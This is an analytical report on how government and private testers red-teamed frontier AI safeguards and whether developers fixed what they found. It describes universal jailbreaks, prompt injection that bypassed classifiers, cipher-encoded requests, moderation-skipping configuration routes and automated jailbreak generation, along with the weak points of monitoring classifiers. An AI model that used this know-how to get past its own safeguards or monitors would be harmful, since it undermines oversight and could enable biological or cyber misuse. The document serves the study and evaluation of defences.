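The case is good evidence that a developer can act quickly on a precise and serious report, but it provides little evidence about repairs before release. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it red-teamed the released product. Customers were already using the vulnerable version, and OpenAI had no launch to postpone. Fixing a live product protects a company's customers and reputation, whereas a fix just before launch may delay the launch.

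OpenAI did not say which part of the attack it had fixed. The attack needed several weaknesses in sequence, so engineers could have stopped it by removing any one of them. They may well have fixed the two software flaws permanently, but it is much less likely that one day was enough to stop the agent from following planted instructions.

### Four months of tests on OpenAI's biological safeguards

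UK AISI began red teaming OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, with meetings about once a week and far more access than a real attacker would have. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again.

The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or giving its classifiers extra training. Some reports described weaknesses in the product's configuration that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Others described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring programs, and OpenAI used these attacks to improve the monitors and measure the improvement.

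According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger over these months. By the end, a tester needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and developing it set off many moderation flags. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who did the same.

In its system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported that government testers had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching, and that all seven also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched them and said it would give the testers the updated system for further testing.

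The GPT-5 card describes weaknesses that OpenAI had not finished fixing when it released the model. UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals, although OpenAI's monitor still flagged the output. One jailbreak got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched". FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, had also found weaknesses, and OpenAI left some of them until after release.

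OpenAI defended the release by arguing that anyone developing the jailbreak would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the safeguards on the earlier product, rejects this kind of defence because a banned user can open another account. OpenAI had tested its enforcement on two days of red-teaming traffic, and its reviewers identified and banned every active tester. This result is encouraging, but it does not show whether the company could have kept a determined person from coming back. OpenAI says it has measures against repeat offenders but does not say how well they work.

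### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mostly concerns one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these programs on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what to allow and block. Both institutes tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

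Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found:

- Prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that mislead an AI system, could bypass the classifiers entirely. Anthropic patched the weaknesses.
- Ciphers and other disguises hid harmful requests. Anthropic improved its detection so that it would recognise such content however the attacker had encoded it.
- Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences made harmful text look harmless. The company made targeted changes to its filters.
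- Another universal jailbreak encoded whole exchanges in a way that the classifiers missed. Anthropic decided against patching only that attack and restructured the safeguard's architecture to deal with the underlying weakness.
- The testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

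The testers found weaknesses both before and after Anthropic deployed its models, but the company does not say which ones were found before deployment. Readers therefore cannot tell how many repairs were ready in time for a release. Any count of completed repairs also depends on when it is made. Anthropic may have finished the incomplete repair in the last example a week later, or it may have found that no complete repair was possible.

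### What each kind of repair can prevent

Developers use the word "fixed" for everything from a small patch to months of redesign. One way to compare these fixes is by how many untried attacks each should also stop.

The shallowest fixes block little beyond the reported attack. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) describes a familiar cycle in which researchers break a chatbot, the company adds a guardrail against that technique, and researchers get around it with a simple change. A narrow patch is still worth making because it stops people who can copy an attack but can't invent one. In conventional software, where a bug has a definite location, fixing it can remove the problem completely.

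Retraining a classifier should achieve more. Engineers add the successful attack to the training examples, usually with many variations, so that the classifier learns to recognise similar attacks too. Nobody can predict how many similar attacks it will recognise, and a stricter classifier tends to block more legitimate requests. OpenAI tested the main monitor for ChatGPT Agent on difficult biology conversations, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. The monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was not dangerous by OpenAI's definition. It should do better on ordinary traffic, since OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, but attackers will also look for difficult cases.

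A configuration change alters which checks apply to which content. When UK AISI found ways for content to avoid OpenAI's moderation, a better classifier would not have helped, because the content never reached it. Once engineers send that content through the classifier, attackers can no longer use that route to avoid moderation, however they word the request. The classifier may still make a mistake, and a later change to the product can open another route.

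A redesign can remove the weakness behind a whole family of attacks. Anthropic's September account does not describe its new architecture, but a later Anthropic post about its next generation of classifiers shows what such work can involve. The original system judged a user's request and the model's answer separately, so an attacker could exploit it by making each look innocent on its own. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the request, which cut successful jailbreak attempts in human red teaming by more than half.

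The new classifier also needed 50% more computing power. To reduce this, Anthropic put a lightweight check in front of it that examines the model's internal activity and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The finished system adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, and refuses fewer harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of red teaming, testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic does not credit a government finding for this design, so it may not be the restructuring the company announced in September, but it addresses the same kind of weaknesses.

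Few developers could complete this kind of redesign in the days between a tester's report and a launch. Developers will usually have to either delay the launch or release the model with a narrower repair and do the deeper work later.

Even a thorough fix protects only the part of the system it covers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a developer may design a monitor for one category of misuse, such as biology, and leave other categories much easier to exploit. Fixes are even more limited for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot patch copies already on other people's computers.

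Fixes may also fail to carry over to the next model. In 2025 FAR.AI told developers about a benchmark that measures how readily models try to persuade people to accept harmful ideas. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that this disclosure and its red teaming of GPT-5 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) then tested whether newer models would comply with requests to persuade people on the most clearly harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of these requests, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost all of them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with fewer than 10%. The rate had also risen and fallen between versions of Gemini 2.5, so Google's fix may never have been stable.

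### Why nobody can calculate a fix rate

The number of weaknesses that testers reported and the number that developers fixed before release are not public, so outsiders can't calculate a fix rate. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the September accounts themselves and chose which cases to include. Both companies wanted to show that voluntary cooperation works, and either could have left out any findings it rejected.

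The governments did not publish their own lists to compare with these accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' posts. This gives the accounts some support, since officials would probably not have promoted a description they knew to be false. But officials can endorse an accurate description of successes without revealing whether there were also failures.

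OpenAI's "seven out of seven" is the closest figure to a rate, but it covers only universal attacks on biological safeguards that also worked on early versions of one product. It can't be combined with the figure of more than a dozen reports, because those reports came from a longer period and included configuration faults as well as jailbreaks. OpenAI says it triaged (assessed and prioritized) all of those reports, but it says only that "some" led to each kind of repair.

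Even a count of the weaknesses fixed would not fully answer this question, as OpenAI's work with private testers shows. In one exercise on GPT-5, participants submitted 277 reports of successful jailbreaks, which OpenAI grouped into six types. Blocking five of the six could have dealt with nearly all the reports or only a few, depending on how many belonged to the sixth. In another exercise, biologists reported 46 potential jailbreaks, but OpenAI judged that only three had produced information of practical use for making a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked those three.

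The total also depends on the developer's own rules about acceptable content. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked 16 specialists with biosafety-related doctorates to attack it. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded the company's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says it either patched each one or, after review, left the product unchanged because its policy allowed the content. Those decisions may all have been correct, but OpenAI does not say how many submissions led to a patch.

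To be useful, a public count would have to list each distinct weakness, its severity, whether it was still unfixed on the day of release, and who confirmed any repair.

UK AISI has published some evidence that does not depend on developers' accounts. Its trends report compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier system's biological safeguards, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI attributes the wider progress on safeguards to extra layers of protection and to companies' greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. It does not name the two systems, and they may come from different companies. The comparison suggests that some developers are doing effective work on safeguards, but it does not show how many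 of UK AISI's reports they acted on.

Newer accounts from developers have not filled the gap. According to a summary by Penligent, OpenAI says that it mitigated the specific attacks that UK AISI reported on GPT-5.6 before release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests by unnamed outside groups on an earlier version of the model. Google says that it reviewed the results and that they confirmed its current approach to assessing and reducing risk is effective. The report does not mention any weakness that these groups found and Google then fixed. A month later Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the organisations that test its models. This is an improvement, but it does not show what Google did about their findings.

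UK AISI alone has tested more than 30 models, but the detailed evidence about repairs comes from two companies and a handful of their products, so their behaviour can't be assumed to be typical.

### Reports that developers rejected or ignored

The September accounts contain no example of a developer refusing to act on a government finding. Developers have refused to act on findings from private researchers, for reasons that could apply equally to government findings.

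Developers sometimes deny that the reported behaviour is a fault. A researcher showed that hidden text could make Google's Gemini give users false information, including directions to malicious websites. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that Google classed this as social engineering, meaning that it deceives a person, and had no plans to fix it. Anthropic took a similar position on its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Researchers warned that a flaw in the protocol could expose up to 200,000 servers to takeover. According to Rankiteo's *Anthropic and Google*, Anthropic declined to change the design because it regarded the behaviour as an explicit part of how the protocol works, which left other companies to protect themselves.

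Such a decision may be justified. Changing a widely used protocol can break the software that depends on it, and a developer can't treat every way of fooling a user as a defect in its product. But a developer that decides which reports count as vulnerabilities also controls its own fix rate. It can claim a perfect record by fixing every vulnerability it accepts, even if it rejects the most awkward reports.

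In other cases the developer is slow or does not answer. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews a series of vulnerabilities in AI agents that one researcher disclosed in August 2025. Vendors had fixed some, but Willison wrote that an "alarming number" were not fixed within the 90 or 120 days the researcher allowed. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now called SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

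A government institute with a signed agreement and regular contact with a company's engineers should get a better response than a stranger writing to a general safety address, but its advantage may be smaller than it appears. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many of the leading developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that these companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. They add that a developer has a reason not to acknowledge a report at all, because a written record of a known risk could support a negligence suit against it. They want an independent body to grade jailbreaks and publish how long each developer takes to fix them. Shortly before they wrote, Anthropic had published a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and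 others, which would help with the grading.

Developers also differ widely in how well they defend their models against known attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000. They found universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated cost of less than $300, and for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at $58, or $24 if the attacker only wanted help with cyberattacks.

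The two companies that published detailed accounts of their repairs in 2025 also had the strongest safeguards in this test. Government findings may have helped, but both companies had also spent more than a year building layered defences. Google has a research agreement with UK AISI too, so access to government testers does not by itself explain the difference. FAR.AI concluded that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against. Google and SpaceXAI could therefore have fixed these weaknesses without government testing.

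## Do the fixes hold, and can testers check them before release?

A repair can stop the attack that testers reported and still leave a system that the same testers could break again within hours. Testers can discover this before release only if they have time to retest between the repair and the launch. In 2026, OpenAI made repairs in response to UK AISI's attacks before two releases. UK AISI did not manage to check the final repair before GPT-5.5 was released in April. Before GPT-5.6 was released in July, UK AISI attacked the system in several rounds, with repairs in between, and broke it every time.

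### GPT-5.5: a repair that UK AISI could not check

GPT-5.5 had several layers of protection against misuse for cyberattacks. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier also sent conversations about cybersecurity to a second model, called a safety reasoner, which checked each answer against OpenAI's policy and blocked the high-risk ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers UK AISI's test of these layers in one short paragraph. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber requests. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every request, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version UK AISI received had a configuration problem. UK AISI therefore could not verify whether the final safeguards worked,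 and OpenAI released the model without that check.

OpenAI does not say what the problem was, when anyone noticed it, or why UK AISI did not get a corrected version before the launch. The amount of work was probably not the obstacle. The original attack took six hours to develop, so repeating it on a corrected version should have taken a day at most, although searching for new attacks would have taken longer. The launch date may have left no time for a second attempt. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, and the company did not need UK AISI's agreement to launch.

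OpenAI responds that other outsiders tested the version it released. Expert red teamers tried to get past the safety reasoner with requests chosen to test the limits of OpenAI's policy, sometimes in longer agentic tasks. According to OpenAI, these campaigns confirmed that later configurations better resisted jailbreak strategies seen earlier. The final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from the campaigns.

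This is useful evidence because it concerns the configuration that customers received, which UK AISI never managed to test properly. But OpenAI's statement covers only jailbreaks from those campaigns, and the company does not say that UK AISI's jailbreak was among them. Blocking known attacks also does not show how long a skilled team would need to find a new one. OpenAI very likely strengthened the safeguards after UK AISI broke them, but it is unknown whether UK AISI would have failed on a second attempt.

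UK AISI could still have checked the repair after the release. It published an evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, but its list of publications up to late October 2026 has no title that mentions a retest of the safeguards.

### GPT-5.6: a new jailbreak in every round

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. The testers had grey-box access, meaning that they could see part of the system's inner workings. Unlike an ordinary attacker, they could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it reaches a verdict), read the exact wording of the policy it applied, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

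UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every testing round up to the launch, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks as an agent, in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of offensive cyber skills, whereas some jailbreaks distort a request so much that the model's help becomes poor.

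OpenAI wrote that, by launch, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI reported. It made a stronger claim about four private red-teaming organisations, saying it had mitigated all their findings before launch. This leaves unclear whether any of UK AISI's jailbreaks still worked on the day of release, though the difference may only be one of wording. UK AISI expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

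Each round after the first was in effect a retest of the previous round's repairs. The fixes for the old jailbreaks may well have held, since OpenAI does not report that any of those jailbreaks worked again. But the repaired system never withstood a new attack by the same team. OpenAI does not describe another UK AISI round after the last repairs, so at launch those repairs were in much the same position as the ones to GPT-5.5. Testing continued during a limited preview, which OpenAI said it held before the general release at the US government's request. OpenAI also said it would work with UK AISI on additional testing.

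OpenAI defends the release by arguing that a jailbreak is only one step towards serious harm. An attacker still has to find a vulnerability, turn it into a working attack and use it against a target without being stopped. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI therefore designed the safeguards mainly against moderately skilled people with few resources who attack many poorly defended systems at once.

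Account enforcement is another of these barriers. When an account's activity crosses a set threshold, OpenAI can review it automatically, and sometimes a person reviews it too. The company can then restrict the account's access to cyber capabilities, suspend the account, or ban it. It also reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. Even if a jailbreak works at first, these measures could keep an attacker from using it for the weeks a serious campaign might take.

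The argument is reasonable, but account enforcement depends on monitoring, and a jailbreak that gets past the monitors may also keep an account below the enforcement threshold. In 2025 OpenAI reported that attempts to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5 set off many flags, but it gives no comparable information about UK AISI's successful sessions with GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber activity in a deliberately difficult test set.

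Inventing a jailbreak also gives OpenAI more chances to notice than copying one, because the inventor makes many failed attempts and a person who receives the finished jailbreak needs far fewer. To protect against copying, OpenAI relies on responding quickly. It runs automated red teaming throughout deployment and says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. This should work well against an attack that spreads on a public forum, but less well against one that a criminal group keeps to itself.

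### Closing one jailbreak and closing a class

A fix may block only the reported jailbreak, or it may block the whole class of attacks that rely on the same weakness. For example, teaching a classifier to read one cipher blocks one jailbreak, while recognising harmful content in any cipher, as Anthropic tried to do in 2025, may block the class. UK AISI expected testers to find "similar" jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which implies that it thought OpenAI had not yet blocked the class.

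A developer can report either result as a fix, so it matters how the developer tested the repair. The easiest test is to replay the reported attack. A harder one is to try systematic variations of it. The most demanding is to give skilled testers time to search for a new attack, whether or not it resembles the old one.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 includes a well-documented case of rerunning an attack after a fix. The company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks. This fell to 0% after OpenAI added further mitigations.

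The drop to zero shows that the repair worked against that attack, but it is weak evidence that the repair would work against others. UK AISI's results suggest that other attacks were not hard to find. Its experts found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI does not give the success rates of these jailbreaks on CyberGym, so it is unclear whether they were stronger than the best automated one. Still, a very large automated search evidently missed weaknesses that people could find.

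OpenAI ran all three kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material loss of protection when OpenAI replayed historical jailbreaks. OpenAI also tried systematic variations on established attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. When it searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations for these and was still testing them when it published the card.

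Astra's cyber safeguards held against variations on the attacks that testers had reported, which is good evidence that the earlier repairs covered more than those exact attacks. The new techniques revealed remaining weaknesses that OpenAI would have missed if it had stopped after the first two tests.

It may be impossible to close every class of jailbreak. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and it aims to make finding one take an attacker considerable time and effort. By that standard, how long the next jailbreak takes to find is a better measure of progress than how many a developer has fixed.

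### How long the next jailbreak takes

An invented example shows the difference. Two developers each go through three rounds of testing and fix the jailbreak found in each round before the next one starts. To find a jailbreak, testers need 6, 7 and 6 hours at the first company, and 6, 20 and 60 hours at the second.

Both companies can truthfully report that testers found three universal jailbreaks and that engineers fixed all three. But the first company's system is about as easy to break after the fixes as before. Its engineers have probably been fixing individual jailbreaks while many similar ones remain. The second company's fixes seem to have blocked the easier attacks, so each new one takes more work. Only the second company's record suggests a stronger system, and a published count of fixes would not show the difference.

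Chance can distort such figures, especially when there are only two or three of them. Suppose testers search blindly, with the same small chance of success each hour. If two systems are equally hard to break, the probability that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). A tenfold gap, like the one between 6 and 60 hours, would appear by luck about 9% of the time. Skilled testers do not search blindly, so the true probability will differ, but a developer should have more than one pair of results before claiming progress.

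The testers also change, because they learn how a system works as they attack it and bring that knowledge to the next round. If the time needed to break the system rises, that is stronger evidence of improvement than it looks, because the testers have also become better at breaking it. If the time stays flat, the result is ambiguous, since the developer may have improved the safeguards about as fast as the testers improved their methods. Davies stresses in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, that attackers and defenders develop together.

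Access matters at least as much, because a tester who can read the safety reasoner's chain of thought should find a jailbreak sooner than one who cannot. UK AISI's times for GPT-5.6 therefore probably understate how long an equally skilled outsider would need. In the same month, FAR.AI's automated attacks found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model in the family. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI and UK AISI used different methods, but a developer that quoted only one could seriously mislead readers.

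Hours of expert work may also become a less informative measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak as testers automate their attacks. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once an attacker has such a tool, the difficulty depends on how much computing time it needs and how many requests it must send. The number of requests also determines how likely the developer is to notice the attack.

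The two OpenAI cases look more like the first invented company than the second. UK AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 in the spring and often only "hours" to jailbreak GPT-5.6 in the summer. Between the two releases, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and it says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. Blocking more traffic does not by itself make a system harder for an expert to defeat. But the comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI made no progress, because it leaves out how much access UK AISI had to GPT-5.5's safeguards and how long each GPT-5.6 jailbreak took. Outsiders could tell the two patterns apart if developers published, for every round of testing, how long each jailbreak took and what access the testers had.

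### What the fortyfold increase compares

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 is more encouraging. Its best-known safeguard finding is that the expert time needed to break a system rose about 40-fold in six months. The figure compares the two unnamed systems whose biological safeguards lasted ten minutes and seven hours.

UK AISI measured how long an expert red teamer took to find a universal attack that made the system answer most of the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. It did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them, and it cautions that the result may not indicate the actual risk.

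UK AISI writes in its own summary that the time needed to get past safeguards is increasing "for certain models and categories of harmful requests". Two systems are too few to establish a general trend, particularly if they came from different developers, though Computer Weekly's report of an increase from minutes to several hours across multiple model generations makes it sound like one.

The gap between ten minutes and seven hours is probably not luck. In a simple model of blind search, two equally strong systems would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. But the two times measure different kinds of work. Testers spent the ten minutes finding and applying a public attack, and the seven hours inventing a new one. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a defence against publicly known attacks, and inventing a new attack on the weaker system might also have taken much longer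 than ten minutes. That defence is still valuable, since most people who want to misuse a model will start with what they can find online.

The figure is very weak evidence about cyber misuse, where UK AISI broke the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The institute found much less progress outside biology, and it often needed far less time to break the same model's safeguards for other kinds of request. One reason it gives is that developers can more easily block a category of request when few people have an innocent use for it. Cyber requests are harder to block because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI's monitoring results for GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. The system caught 94.8% of high-risk material in the biology test set and 80.6% in the cyber set, although the two sets may not be equally hard.

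Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the effort a developer put into building, testing and deploying its defences mattered most. A developer that thoroughly repaired one model therefore still has to work on protecting the next.

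UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, including the one that took seven hours to break. It still thinks stronger safeguards are worth having, because they delay the point at which misuse becomes easy and common, giving governments and companies time to strengthen their own defences. It also thinks a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack.

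### Repairs in newer models

Fixes that worked on one model can fail on the next, even when the developer keeps the same safeguards. OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity, separately for each model because the patterns differ. A successful retest of one model is therefore weak evidence that the fixes will hold in the next.

OpenAI's tests of its models without their classifiers show that progress can be uneven. The company assembled a fixed set of attacks on biology, violence and cybersecurity topics. On cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 refused 57.0% of the attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0% and GPT-6 Astra 91.5%. On high-risk biology, refusals fell from 11.5% for GPT-5.5 to 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 97.3% for Astra.

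These numbers somewhat overstate Astra's gain, because the attacks came from models that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the gain is unlikely to come only from memorising known attacks. The scores for the two earlier models suggest that between April and July OpenAI mostly repaired the surrounding system rather than the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supports this reading. It says that the company concentrated on system-level protections for GPT-5.6 and invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra.

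OpenAI and its contractors did this retesting. In the Astra card's chapter on safeguards, OpenAI describes its own red teaming, a biosecurity organisation's test of refusals, and work by private red teams, who found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The chapter reports no safeguard test by UK AISI, and so no government check on whether the weaknesses UK AISI had found in GPT-5.6 were gone. UK AISI did have access to some version of Astra, since on 28 September it published a study of the model's behaviour in simulations.

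In its next major release, OpenAI changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for the problem and reporting it. But a stricter refusal boundary mainly makes the model refuse more requests, and it may not restore whatever had made the earlier model harder to jailbreak.

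Anthropic uses a different safeguard for Claude Fable 5. When its classifiers detect cyber use, they switch the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as the older model on cyber tests. The protection depends on the classifiers, because an attacker who got past them could use the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This doesn't rule out less severe ones, and the strength of the evidence depends on how long people searched and how Anthropic defines "critical".

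UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra too, and published results in December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the models UK AISI tested lacked the cyber guardrails of the public versions. According to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language report *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства*, OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the company applied stricter safeguards at launch. The test was a capability evaluation, so it could not show whether those safeguards would have stopped an attacker from using the model.

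## Do published scores change what developers release?

In April 2026, UK AISI gave two models similar scores for cyberattack capability, but their developers released them very differently. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT and relied on safeguards to limit misuse. If government scores determined releases, the two companies should have acted more alike. This is the closest comparison available, but the scores are rough, and the models may have differed in other ways that affected the release decisions.

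### Two models with similar scores

UK AISI gave both models two kinds of cyber test. One was a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the hardest, expert-level tasks. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

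The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a UK AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the expert tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did slightly better on the network test. The figures differ in other publications. UK AISI had published its first Mythos Preview results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and OpenAI included UK AISI's early GPT-5.5 results in its system card. UK AISI updated the network results for both models in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

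| Source | Expert tasks: Mythos Preview | Expert tasks: GPT-5.5 | Complete network attacks: Mythos Preview | Complete network attacks: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, first Mythos post | 73% | – | 3 in 10 | – |
| OpenAI, system card | – | 66.7% | – | 1 in 10 |
| The Decoder | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| AISI, later post | – | – | 6 in 10 (newer version) | 3 in 10 |

Mythos Preview leads on the expert tasks by 73% to 66.7% in the earlier documents, but GPT-5.5 leads by 71.4% to 68.6% in the later comparison.

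None of these gaps means much. UK AISI averages five runs of each task, and every percentage in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 105, which suggests 21 tasks with five runs each. If so, GPT-5.5's lead in the later comparison came from three extra successful runs. OpenAI gives its model's 66.7% score a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

### Ten attempts are too few to rank the models

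Chance matters even more in the network simulation. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For two successes in ten, the range starts at about 3%, the rate at which a model would succeed two or more times only 2.5% of the time. It ends at about 56%, the rate at which a model would succeed two or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. For three successes in ten, the range is about 7% to 65%.

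The two ranges overlap almost completely, so testers cannot use the simulation to rank the models. If both models really succeeded a quarter of the time, their totals after ten attempts each would still differ about four times out of five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 20% and 30%, testers would need about 290 attempts with each model. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, so a test of that size would be very expensive.

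Even the later gap of six completions to three could be due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps completed is a better measure because it also counts the steps completed in failed attempts. In the comparison The Decoder reports, both models averaged about 22 of the 32 steps.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated network attack, and one success is enough to show that a model can do it. UK AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended system, because the simulated network has no active defenders and the test does not penalize actions that would set off an alarm.

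Later CAISI tests complicate the comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, also gives scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on capture-the-flag tasks, 70.5% to 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, each with a margin of error of about one point.

That gap is too large to dismiss as noise. It may not extend to other targets, because every ExploitBench task involves the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. CAISI also left the models' trained refusals in place, which may have lowered either model's score. Still, writing working exploits is one of the abilities that would most help an attacker. Anthropic may have seen a similar lead in its own tests and had a better reason for caution than UK AISI's scores suggest.

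### How a score enters a release decision

Developers judge test results against risk thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, the same as its two predecessors.

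UK AISI's simulation could hardly have changed that rating, even if GPT-5.5 had completed it in all ten attempts, because the threshold for Critical concerns hardened targets and the simulated network was undefended. OpenAI relied mainly on its own tests against widely used, well-protected software. GPT-5.5 researched these targets for days and found credible flaws, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. It also passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network scenarios, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.5's weaker results in finding and exploiting new flaws kept it below Critical.

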